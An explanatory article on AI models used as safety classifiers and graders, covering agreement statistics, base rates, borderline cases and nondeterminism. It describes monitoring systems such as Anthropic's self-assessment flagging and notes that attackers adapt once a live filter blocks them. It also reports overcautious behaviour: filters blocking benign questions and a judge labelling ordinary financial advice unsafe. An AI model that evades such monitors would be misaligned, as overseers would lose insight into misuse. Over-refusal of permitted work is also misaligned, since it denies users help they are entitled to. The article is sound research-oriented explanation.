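# AI models as safety classifiers and graders: reliability, calibration and sensitivity to prompt wording

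## What does a model do when it grades text for safety?

A safety judge is an AI model that labels a piece of text, normally as "harmful" or "not harmful", sometimes with a score or a category of harm attached. The text may be a question to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, or a whole conversation. The label, or verdict, depends on a policy, which is the definition of harm the judge must apply. Many judges receive the policy in a grading prompt, a block of instructions that may also include a scoring rubric, worked examples and the required answer format.

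Companies and researchers use models to grade text for safety because there is too much of it for people to read. The classifiers that monitor Anthropic's Claude models have to process trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Research involves less text but has the same problem. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether chatbots refuse unsafe requests, put 440 requests to each of 56 models, which produced 24,640 responses to label.

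### Filtering, flagging and benchmarking

A live filter checks messages during a conversation. Anthropic runs several at once, each a Claude model with either a grading prompt or special training for one type of violation. When a filter fires, the company can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Filters have to be quick, and their owners choose whether they should err toward blocking too much or too little. Anthropic accepts in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that its filters will block some benign or borderline uses, because the model's growing skill at cyberattacks called for a wider safety margin. Ordinary users notice the effects, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking the earlier Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade.

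Flagging for human review happens afterwards, so a delay of minutes or hours does little damage. The judge marks conversations, and people look at the most worrying ones. A reviewer can also look across many conversations, which helps catch misuse that seems innocent in any single request. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026, looks for misuse spread over many requests by business customers whose conversations stay in their own cloud.

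In a benchmark, the judge labels thousands of responses, and the share labeled "harmful" is the result that a developer publishes or a regulator reads. Nobody acts on a single verdict, so a wrong one doesn't block a user, but it does shift the percentage, and it may shift it more for one model than for another. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on tests somebody built, so the claim is only as sound as those tests.

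### Kinds of judge

The oldest method needs no AI model. A script searches a response for stock refusal phrases and counts the response as compliance if it finds none. This can produce errors in both directions, because a chatbot can open with an apology and then help anyway, or open with "Sure" and then give nothing useful.

Guard models are judges that developers train specifically to sort prompts or responses into safe and unsafe. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a set of classifiers for Polish, traces the approach back to Llama Guard and lists successors such as ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard. Most are small enough to run with little compute. A guard model typically writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names a category from a fixed list.

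Older moderation classifiers learn only from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the policy itself. It has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. Written rules can still shape the training examples. For the classifiers in *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic generated the examples from a written list of what Claude may and may not help with.

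*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common safety judges are general models with a grading prompt. An evaluator can change the policy by editing a paragraph of the prompt. The drawbacks are cost and drift, since a vendor may update the model without changing its name, making earlier results impossible to reproduce.

Reasoning classifiers combine the two ideas. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss-safeguard models for safety classification, but they take the policy as an input and reason from it before giving a verdict. This takes more computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total compute for safety reasoning, and *LPG* (2026), which proposes faster policy-reading guards, found that guards that write out their reasoning were more than ten times slower. Reading the policy doesn't guarantee better verdicts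 either, as OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

How much does the kind of judge matter? *SORRY-Bench* gives the clearest older comparison. Six of its authors labelled 7,040 responses by hand as fulfilling or refusing the request, and then measured how well automated judges agreed with them on 4,400 of these. They used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

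κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About 70% of the human labels were "refusal", so a judge that always answered "refusal" would agree with people about 70% of the time. Its kappa would be zero, because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Kappa × 100 | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 37.3 | about 0 s |
| Llama Guard 2 (guard model) | 39.0 | 13 s |
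| WildGuard (guard model) | 60.6 | 13 s |
| GPT-4o with a grading prompt | 78.9 | 260 s |
| Mistral 7B, trained on the human labels | 81.0 | 11 s |
| GPT-3.5, trained on the human labels | 83.8 | 112 s |

These scores are for models from 2024 and are out of date. The ranking also needs some care, because the judges at the bottom of the table were trained on labels from the same six people who labeled the test, while Llama Guard 2 uses a different definition of unsafe. Part of its low score may reflect that difference in policy rather than a failure to understand the text. Still, a later comparison points the same way on general models. *SoSBench* (2025), which tests chatbots on hazardous scientific requests, compared string matching, two guard models, a moderation service and prompted general models against human labels. GPT-5 with a grading prompt was the most accurate and matched the human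 labels 85% of the time.

### One response through the pipeline

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether to stop paying rent because the heating has failed. The chatbot replies that it is not a lawyer and then explains how to withhold rent. An evaluator wants to know whether this response is harmful.

The policy comes first, and in this example it nearly determines the grade. *SORRY-Bench* includes legal advice among its 44 categories and notes that some developers will find it acceptable and others too risky. It counts a response as fulfilment if it gives substantial content that directly helps with the request, regardless of the disclaimer. Under a policy that allows legal advice, the same response is harmless.

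Alloula and colleagues split the judge's task into two steps. The judge first works out what the text is about and how severe it is, then applies the policy to that reading. They write the verdict as f(x | s) = g(h(x), s), where x is the text, s is the policy, h extracts a category and a severity, and g uses these and the policy to label the text safe or unsafe. In their example, the sentence "women have historically been discriminated against" belongs to the category of violence and hate, but it has low severity because it is neutral information, so it is safe under their policy. A judge can fail by misreading the text, or by reading it correctly but applying a policy other than the one in the prompt. An evaluator cannot tell which of these happened from the final label alone.

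Next the evaluator writes the grading prompt, deciding whether to include worked examples and where to put the policy. In the *SORRY-Bench* comparison, adding examples raised GPT-4o's kappa from 78.9 to 79.6 but lowered Mistral 7B's from 53.9 to 13.6. *CourtGuard* (2026), a study of judges that adapt to new policies, followed OpenAI's official layout for gpt-oss-safeguard, with the reasoning effort set to medium in a system message, the policy in a developer message and the text to be graded in a user message.

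A judge that is given only the user's prompt performs prompt classification, and one that is also given the reply performs response classification. The two tasks can produce different labels for the same exchange, because a model may properly refuse a harmful request. Some judges report several labels, and the evaluator needs a rule for combining them. One rule in *CourtGuard* gives the verdict "unsafe" when the prompt is harmful and the response complies.

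The judge may reason in writing before it answers. When *SORRY-Bench* prompted GPT-4o to think step by step, kappa fell from 78.9 to 74.9 and the run took more than four times as long. GPT-4o predates the current reasoning systems, so the result may well not carry over to them.

Output formats vary a good deal. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for judges that take their policy in the prompt, reproduces the official instructions for several of them. DynaGuard answers PASS or FAIL for a numbered list of rules. Another format asks for "SAFE" or one or more category codes, with a whole-number risk score from 0 to 100. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, which might well apply to our tenant. Somebody then has to decide whether to count "controversial" as harmful in the final figure.

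A program has to extract the verdict from whatever the judge wrote, and this sometimes fails. Some judges produce malformed answers, and some decline to answer because the unsafe request triggers their training to refuse. When told to reason step by step, Llama 3 8B declined so often that its kappa was −50.8, because *SORRY-Bench* scored each missing verdict as a disagreement with the human label. An evaluator could instead drop those cases, run them again, or count them as harmful. If a judge gave no usable answer on 22 of 440 responses, counting them all as harmful rather than harmless would raise the measured rate of harmful responses by five percentage points.

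Where the judge gives a score, a threshold turns it into a verdict. Guard models do not usually state a probability, but an evaluator can compute one. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a number called a logit to every candidate. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits z of the two label words and rescale them so that the results add up to one:

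p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

If "unsafe" has a logit of 2 and "safe" a logit of 1, the result is 0.73. The tenant's reply then counts as harmful at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. A result of 0.73 often does not mean that such verdicts are right 73% of the time. A judge that writes the more likely of the two words is using a fixed threshold of 0.5, even if nobody chose it. *FlexGuard* (2026) objects to binary labels because platforms differ in how strict they want to be, and a label alone gives them nothing to adjust. It proposes a continuous risk score instead.

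Finally, the evaluator calculates the measured harmful rate by dividing the number of responses labeled "harmful" by the number graded. This rate depends on all the earlier decisions. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots that look up documents before answering, gave the same responses to three guard models. Llama Guard flagged 14%, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Judges with similar rates can still flag rather different responses. Llama Guard and WildGuard had the largest gap in their rates but agreed most on individual responses, with a kappa of 0.66, while ShieldGemma reached only 0.47 and 0.48 with the other two.

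### Counting the mistakes

To measure how often a judge is wrong, an evaluator needs a standard for which texts are harmful. Evaluators usually use human labels, although human labellers also disagree. Each text then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the judge flagged it.

A hypothetical chatbot service has a million conversations, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its judge flags 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which would be respectable performance for a filter.

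| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Judge passes | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Sensitivity, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful texts that the judge flags: 950 out of 1,000, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless texts that it passes: 989,010 out of 999,000, or 99%. The remaining 1% is the false positive rate.
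- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly harmful: 950 out of 10,940, or about 9%.
- The base rate is the share of all texts that are truly harmful: 0.1%.

So about ten out of every eleven flags are mistakes, from a judge that is right on 95% of harmful texts and 99% of harmless ones. The reason is simply that there are 999 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and 1% of a very large group outnumbers 95% of a very small one. In general:

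precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because this judge is correct on 99.0% of conversations, while a judge that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.9%.

The same judge would have much higher precision on a benchmark. People labelled 30.4% of the *SORRY-Bench* responses as fulfilling the request, and at that base rate the formula gives a precision of about 98%. The measured rate would be 29.6%, close to the true rate. On the live service, the measured rate is 1.09%, eleven times the true rate. Precision figures from a benchmark therefore don't apply to live traffic, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not.

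A filter's false positives can make a simple pass mark unreliable. Anthropic's developer guide *Define success criteria and build evaluations* suggests, as an example of a good safety criterion, that a content filter should flag less than 0.1% of 10,000 outputs, or fewer than ten. If every output were harmless, a filter with a 1% false positive rate would still flag about 100, and the chatbot would fail.

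Catching more harmful conversations would barely improve the live filter's precision, which would be about 9% even if it caught all 1,000. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 49%. A second review of flagged text can also raise it. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs a small, fast classifier that misses little, and passes what it flags to a slower reasoning model. If a second judge with the same error rates reviewed the 10,940 flags above and its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's, about 900 true flags and 100 false ones would remain, a precision of 90%. Assuming unrelated mistakes is generous, because two models with similar training tend to misjudge the same texts.

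### A model that assesses its own conversations

Anthropic's self-assessment system, in use since June 2026, adds a short hidden instruction after Claude replies to a user, asking it to assess the conversation so far. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists what Claude returns: whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, a priority score for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes less computation than a separate judge, which would have to process the whole conversation again. Claude has just processed it, and the results of that computation are still in memory. The extra work is less than 2% of the computation, according to a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), which puts the figure for some separate classifiers at nearly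 a quarter.

At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful. Among those that the classifier rated high priority, it caught 94%. Model size matters a great deal. 凤凰网 describes a test on four models in which the smallest caught about 16% and the largest 96%, at the same false positive rate.

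Anthropic uses the system to find accounts for review rather than to block messages. Every night it groups the accumulated flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team. When Anthropic's researchers tried it as a live filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker knows at once that something in the message needs changing. Grouping flags also helps with the base-rate problem above. At a base rate of 0.1%, a judge with 78% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would raise about thirteen false flags for each true one, so reviewing every flag would overwhelm the safety team. Repeated flags on one account are better evidence, though weaker than they appear, because a biology teacher who asks similar questions all week may trigger the same mistake each time.

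The 78% figure measures agreement between self-assessment and the "stronger prompted classifier", which is itself a model with a grading prompt. It equals sensitivity only if that classifier is right. Suppose the classifier flags 900 of 1,000 truly harmful conversations and nothing else. Self-assessment then catches 702 of those 900, plus anywhere from none to all of the 100 that the classifier missed, so its true sensitivity is between about 70% and 80%. If the classifier also flags harmless conversations, the range widens.

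The comparison can also be unfair to self-assessment. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify. If the reference classifier had passed those conversations, each discovery would count as a false positive. The figures would not show errors that both judges share. Some shared errors would be unsurprising, because Claude learned the task from assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and is likely to have the same blind spots. Only labels from outside the model family, which in practice means labels from people, could show how large the shared error is.

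## What makes a case borderline, and what is the right verdict?

Borderline cases are texts near the line a policy draws, on which careful people, or repeated judgments by one model, reach different verdicts. Human labels are a weaker check on a judge in these cases. Some test sets contain hardly any of them. For example, *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found that fewer than 1% of its cases were ambiguous. In others, borderline cases account for most of a judge's apparent mistakes. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a test of models that process sound and video, analysed 39 responses on which human annotators and a panel of five models disagreed about harm. The severity was borderline in 24, the answer depended on cultural context in 10, and only 5 were clear errors by the models.

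### Why people disagree

A case can be borderline because the policy is vague. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) gives the example of a rule against "offensive language", which leaves open whether a teacher may quote an insult in order to explain it. Similarly, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) notes that "minimize harm" could cover only physical harm or could include emotional and reputational harm, and that a model may switch unpredictably between the two readings. Courts use precedent and appeals to limit such switching. The paper reports tests of two substitutes for these on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. One was to rewrite the ambiguous rules, and the other was to add instructions on how to interpret them. Both made verdicts more consistent across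 a panel of interpreters.

Partial compliance causes trouble even under a clear rule. Suppose a user asks for the full lyrics of a recent song, and the chatbot declines to quote them but then paraphrases every line. It has refused and also gone some way toward doing what the user asked. *CourtGuard* traced some of its disagreements with existing labels to answers like this, which open with a refusal and then help. Grading prompts also treat them differently. Among those that *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) collected, one requires a harmful response to answer the task comprehensively, while another requires only harmful content that addresses the request. (Copyright is also the category whose verdicts depend most on how the grading prompt is worded.)

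Other texts are safe for one reader and risky for another. Advice to take ibuprofen for a headache is fine for most adults but could hurt someone with kidney disease. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a model rate the safety of chatbots' health and finance advice on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for a user with a given profile. For highly vulnerable users, the rating of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The study did not compare the model's ratings with people's, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. Context doesn't always matter, though. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) draws on CASE-Bench, a dataset that pairs each of 450 requests with a safe and an unsafe context and has 21 people label each combination. In three of the dataset's 45 categories, including the promotion of social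 stereotypes, the context did not significantly change the labels.

A judge may also lack a fact that would settle the matter. If a character in a crime story explains how to open a locked door, the scene is harmless if the method is invented but closer to instructions if it works. A judge that knows nothing about locks can't tell which it is. Human judges have the same problem. In the study of harmful content in harmless tasks, one of the two annotators did not know some of the obscure terms. Users won't necessarily supply the missing facts either. Kempermann and colleagues added personal details to users' questions, choosing either those people said they would disclose or those professionals thought most relevant, and the gap in safety scores remained.

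Finally, people who have the same rule and the same facts may disagree because their values differ. Oesterling and colleagues describe a conversation in which a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters labelled this unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. This is only one example, and they do not claim that education caused the difference. They also note that vagueness and differing values are hard to separate, because whoever clarifies a policy has to choose whose values it will follow.

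Plain mistakes can look the same in the data. Some raters in that dataset called a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although their task was to label the chatbot's reply. Better training would fix this, but not a vague policy, which needs rewriting, or a conflict of values, which people have to discuss and decide.

### How human labels are made

Majority vote is the most common way to settle the right verdict. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the guard model of that name, had three people label each of the 1,725 prompts and responses in its test set. It took the majority label as correct and removed items on which no two annotators agreed. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that operate computers, also left out disputed cases. Its two annotators agreed on 210 of 216 records, and the judge matched them on 202 of those 210. Leaving out six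 cases hardly matters here, but on a harder test set the same practice would remove the cases most likely to reveal the judge's errors.

Some labels that appear to come from people are partly produced by models. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training guard models, people labelled whole dialogues. When they voted "unsafe", a panel of models decided whether the chatbot's response was harmful or only the user's request was. Testing a judge model against those response labels therefore partly measures its agreement with other models.

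Expert adjudication sends disputes to a specialist. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that use phones, two experts labelled each output independently and flagged the uncertain ones, and a third expert resolved the disputes. The study calculated agreement before the third expert stepped in, so the figure reflects the first two experts' independent judgments. The annotators for *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) instead discussed their ambiguous cases until they reached consensus, a process that can produce full agreement however much annotators disagreed at first.

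Graded scales leave room for a middle verdict. *GuardTrace-VL* has a "potentially harmful" label worth 0.5, and the five-point scale in *Jagged Judges* (2026) reserves its middle level for content that partially violates the policy. But raters then have to agree on two or more boundaries between labels instead of one. In *Beyond Creed* (2026), two model judges had a kappa of 0.705 when choosing between two labels and 0.637 when "borderline" was a third option.

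All these methods usually end in a single label, which looks the same whether raters split 51 to 49 or 100 to 0. The label also depends on who did the rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) simulated decisions to allow or block a text. Decisions based on one person's rating differed from the whole population's decision on 30% of items.

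A few datasets keep every rater's answer. The conversation about tea comes from *DICES Dataset* (2023), which records individual ratings along with the raters' demographics. Oesterling and colleagues used a part of it in which 123 people rated each of 350 conversations. They found that most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority had labelled safe, so training a model on majority labels would leave out those objections. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and they disagreed most at middle-to-high levels of harm. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) lists more public datasets of this kind.

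### What agreement statistics measure

Two judges that call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time, even if they disagree on the hard cases. If each labels 95% of texts "safe" at random, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. If they actually agree on 92%, Cohen's kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

*MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, compared an AI judge with two experts on 100 dialogues. Agreement ranged from 78% to 87%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged only from 0.33 to 0.39. Raw agreement can therefore overstate reliability. Kappa can also understate it, because kappa becomes unstable when one label is very rare, so it makes sense to report both.

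Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, and in *WildGuard* it was 0.72 for whether the chatbot had refused but only 0.50 for whether its response was harmful. Krippendorff's alpha also works for any number of raters, and can treat a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 1 and 2:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

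An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff advises against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67. Neither statistic measures whether the raters are right.

Expert raters can also disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to mental-health messages on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the responses rather than the raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales, where values below 0.40 count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more on suicide and self-harm than on ADHD.

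Agreement was lowest on how clearly the chatbot stated its limits, with an alpha of −0.20. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2, because very few reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Alpha was negative because the two applied different standards quite consistently.

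### Financial advice and violence

A study published in May 2026 compared judges on subtle and obvious harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, assembled 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 requests involving violence, crime and similar harms. GPT-4o Mini answered them all. Six models then judged each answer on six yes-or-no criteria, in English and in translations into five other languages. These are the results for English, where "overlap" is the percentage of matching answers:

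| Criterion | Advice: alpha | Advice: overlap | Violence: alpha | Violence: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −0.04 | 73.8% | 0.60 | 92.0% |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 | 90.1% | 0.78 | 90.2% |
| Refusal | 0.40 | 99.8% | 0.90 | 95.5% |
| Warnings | 0.13 | 82.2% | 0.52 | 80.6% |
| Explanation | 0.54 | 77.1% | 0.52 | 77.2% |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 | 85.4% | 0.03 | 53.8% |

The judges agreed on whether advice was safe no more often than chance would predict. Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of the advice unsafe, explaining that an AI should not give such advice in regulated fields. Averaged over the languages, it matched the other judges on only 45% of safety verdicts, while the published averages imply that the other five matched one another on about 93%. But every judge's average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.10 or lower,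 so the other five probably agreed mainly because they called nearly everything safe.

The disagreement may come largely from a vague policy rather than a fault in Haiku. The grading prompt's examples of unsafe content include "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences". Haiku may have applied this literally, while the other judges looked for bad advice.

The judges were also inconsistent with themselves. Alpha for a single judge's safety verdicts across ten rewrites of each advice response ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. Some rewrites made the answer sound more or less confident, which could reasonably affect how safe it is, so translation is a fairer test. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled safe an English response that predicted a woman's credit score with no explanation or disclaimer, then labelled the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking them. A human annotator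 agreed with the unsafe verdict.

The gap between advice and violence may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the type of response changed along with the subject. GPT-4o Mini mostly refused the violent requests or gave standard disclaimers, and refusals are easy to recognise. The study had no human labels, so it measured consistency but not accuracy. Several of the judges are also small or old by late 2026 standards.

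### A simple threshold model

The more borderline texts a benchmark contains, the more a change to the grading prompt can shift its measured harmful rate. In a simple model, each text has a perceived severity, the judge flags every text above a threshold, and changing the prompt moves that threshold. Only the texts between the old and new thresholds get a different verdict. If 50 of 1,000 texts fall in that range, the measured rate changes by 5 percentage points. If 300 do, it changes by 30.

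The model also explains why two judges can disagree mostly in one direction. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), annotators reviewed 76 responses that a judge had labelled unsafe and 76 that it had labelled safe. On average, they changed 11.33% of the unsafe labels to safe but only 1.67% of the safe labels to unsafe, which is what we would expect if the judge's line is stricter than theirs.

Moving the line can change which of two chatbots looks safer. Suppose that, out of 1,000 responses each, chatbot A gives 100 clearly harmful ones and 50 in the band, while chatbot B gives 60 and 150. If the line is above the band, A has a harmful response rate of 10% and B has 6%, but if the line is below it, the rates are 15% and 21%. Such reversals may not happen often, since the three judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* reported different rates but generally consistent trends when averaged over many samples.

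This is a simplification, because real judges also give different verdicts on identical input, and a new prompt can change how a judge reads a text as well as how strict it is. If only strictness changed, every flip would go in the same direction. When 40 of 1,000 texts flip to harmful and 35 flip to harmless, the share judged harmful rises by only half a percentage point although 75 verdicts have changed, so an evaluator should count flips in both directions.

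Severity does not always fit on one scale. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues differed in overall strictness, with average ratings from 3.64 to 4.19. But they also disagreed about how the qualities they rated relate to each other. The correlation between scores for empathy and for stating the chatbot's limits was 0.90 for one psychiatrist and 0.05 for another. Moving a single threshold would not reproduce that disagreement.

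### Can a judge be wrong where people split?

On one view, a judge's task is to apply a given policy, so any verdict that departs from the policy is wrong, no matter how many people agree with it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this approach prescriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They tested it by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people and measuring agreement within each group. Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions on whether each post was hateful, 0.15 in the group given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines.

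A sufficiently detailed policy can remove much of the apparent disagreement about harm. Under this approach, when annotators disagree, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear, and the problem should be fixed. A judge that keeps applying its own definition of harm after the policy changes is wrong.

No guidelines cover every text, and agreement shows only that people can follow a rule, not that the rule is good. One more sentence in the psychiatrists' rubric, on whether a response must state that it comes from an AI, could have settled many of their ratings, but it would not have shown which of them was right about what patients need. Jafari and colleagues object to averaging for a similar reason. When one expert gives a 4 and another a 2, the average of 3 matches neither expert's standard.

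The other answer is that the correct label is a distribution of annotators' judgments. Plank argues that variation between annotators often reflects real differences of opinion or several plausible answers, and that treating it as noise discards information. On this view, if 60 of 100 people consider a text harmful, the target is 60%. A judge that gives it a 95% chance of being harmful is wrong, even though its verdict matches the majority.

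Li and colleagues found some support for this in *PluriHarms*, using a set of prompts they had deliberately filled with borderline cases. WildGuard's yes-or-no labels differed from the human ratings by an average of 40 points out of 100, slightly worse than random guessing at 39. Its probabilities were slightly better, at 36. GPT-4.1 was off by 26 points, or by 20 when it had examples of each person's earlier ratings.

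Distributions of annotators' labels also have problems. Someone has to decide whose opinions count, and Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative distribution requires dozens or hundreds of annotators per text. Some disagreement also comes from carelessness. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what each annotator believes the label should be from how consistently they express that belief, which a simple vote count mixes together.

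Guerdan and colleagues add that a forced choice hides when raters find both answers reasonable. They suggest letting raters select every label they could defend, or adding a "maybe" option. In their test on toxic comments, the usual method of comparing judges' answers with a single correct label could select a judge that performed 34% worse than the best alternative.

A live filter that uses the distribution of people's judgments still needs a single cutoff for deciding what to block. With a cutoff of 50%, it blocks a text that 60% of people consider harmful, but with a cutoff of 70%, it allows the same text. Guerdan and colleagues call this cutoff a policy decision.

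The prescriptive approach is better for a filter with a written policy, because users need consistent treatment and the owner can rewrite the policy wherever annotators disagree. A benchmark meant to measure harm in general has no such policy, so its results should show the disagreement. Suppose nearly everyone finds 40 of 1,000 responses harmful and annotators disagree about another 110. Reporting both numbers is more informative than reporting a single rate, which could be anywhere from 4% to 15% depending on how strict the judge is.

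## Does a judge give the same verdict twice?

A judge usually repeats its verdict when it grades the same text again, but it may not on borderline cases. An evaluator needs to know how often verdicts change on a rerun before testing anything else. If 12 verdicts flip after someone edits the grading prompt, the new wording may be the cause, or about as many might have flipped on a rerun with the old wording.

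### Where the variation comes from

Much of it is deliberate. A language model picks each word by a weighted lottery, and its logits set the odds. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the lottery favours the likeliest word. With temperature included, the earlier formula for the probability of "unsafe" becomes:

p(unsafe) = e^(z(unsafe)/T) / (e^(z(safe)/T) + e^(z(unsafe)/T))

The tenant's reply in the earlier example had a logit of 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe". At a temperature of 1, the judge labels it unsafe in 73% of runs and safe in 27%. At 0.5 the split is 88 to 12, and at 0.1 the judge answers "safe" about once in 22,000 runs. At zero, it always picks the word with the higher logit. Lowering the temperature makes little difference in clear cases. With logits of 6 and 1, the judge already writes "unsafe" 99.3% of the time at a temperature of 1.

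Evaluators who don't set the temperature get the provider's default. Anthropic's *Method* page lists its default as 1.0. Other defaults can differ between models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.8 reasons before answering only if the request asks for it, while Opus 5 does so unless the request turns it off. An evaluator who switches between these models without specifying this setting therefore also changes whether the judge reasons first.

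The provider may also update the model. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses judges to check its chatbots' responses. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, report that a vendor's upgrade to one judge cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day. The chatbots had not become less accurate, but the company took some time to confirm that. Regrading a fixed set of texts every week would reveal such a change, but running a judge ten times in one afternoon would not, because all ten runs would probably use the same version.

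### Why temperature zero is not enough

Even at temperature zero, which removes random sampling, the same input often produces different outputs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can change when the order of addition changes.

Computers round as they go, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model does a huge number of these sums for every word.

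The order of the chip's additions changes because providers process many users' requests together in batches. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the problem to changes in batch size. A busy server uses larger batches, and the chip then splits up its sums differently. The verdict on a text can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

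In one test, the company asked a Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 responses matched. In a separate speed test, the fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. Evaluators who run their own judge can use the fix, but customers of a commercial service can't install it.

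Rounding errors are tiny, so they can flip a one-word verdict only when the two labels have nearly equal logits. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that models choosing the safer of two responses sometimes changed their choice between runs at temperature zero, and interpreted these changes as the result of such near-ties. If so, a flip may mean only that the judge rates the two responses as about equally safe, which isn't necessarily a fault.

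Judges that reason before answering have more chances to diverge between runs, because one different word early on can lead to a different argument and then a different verdict. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that reasoning models are especially prone to this, and that batch size and the number and version of the chips all affect it.

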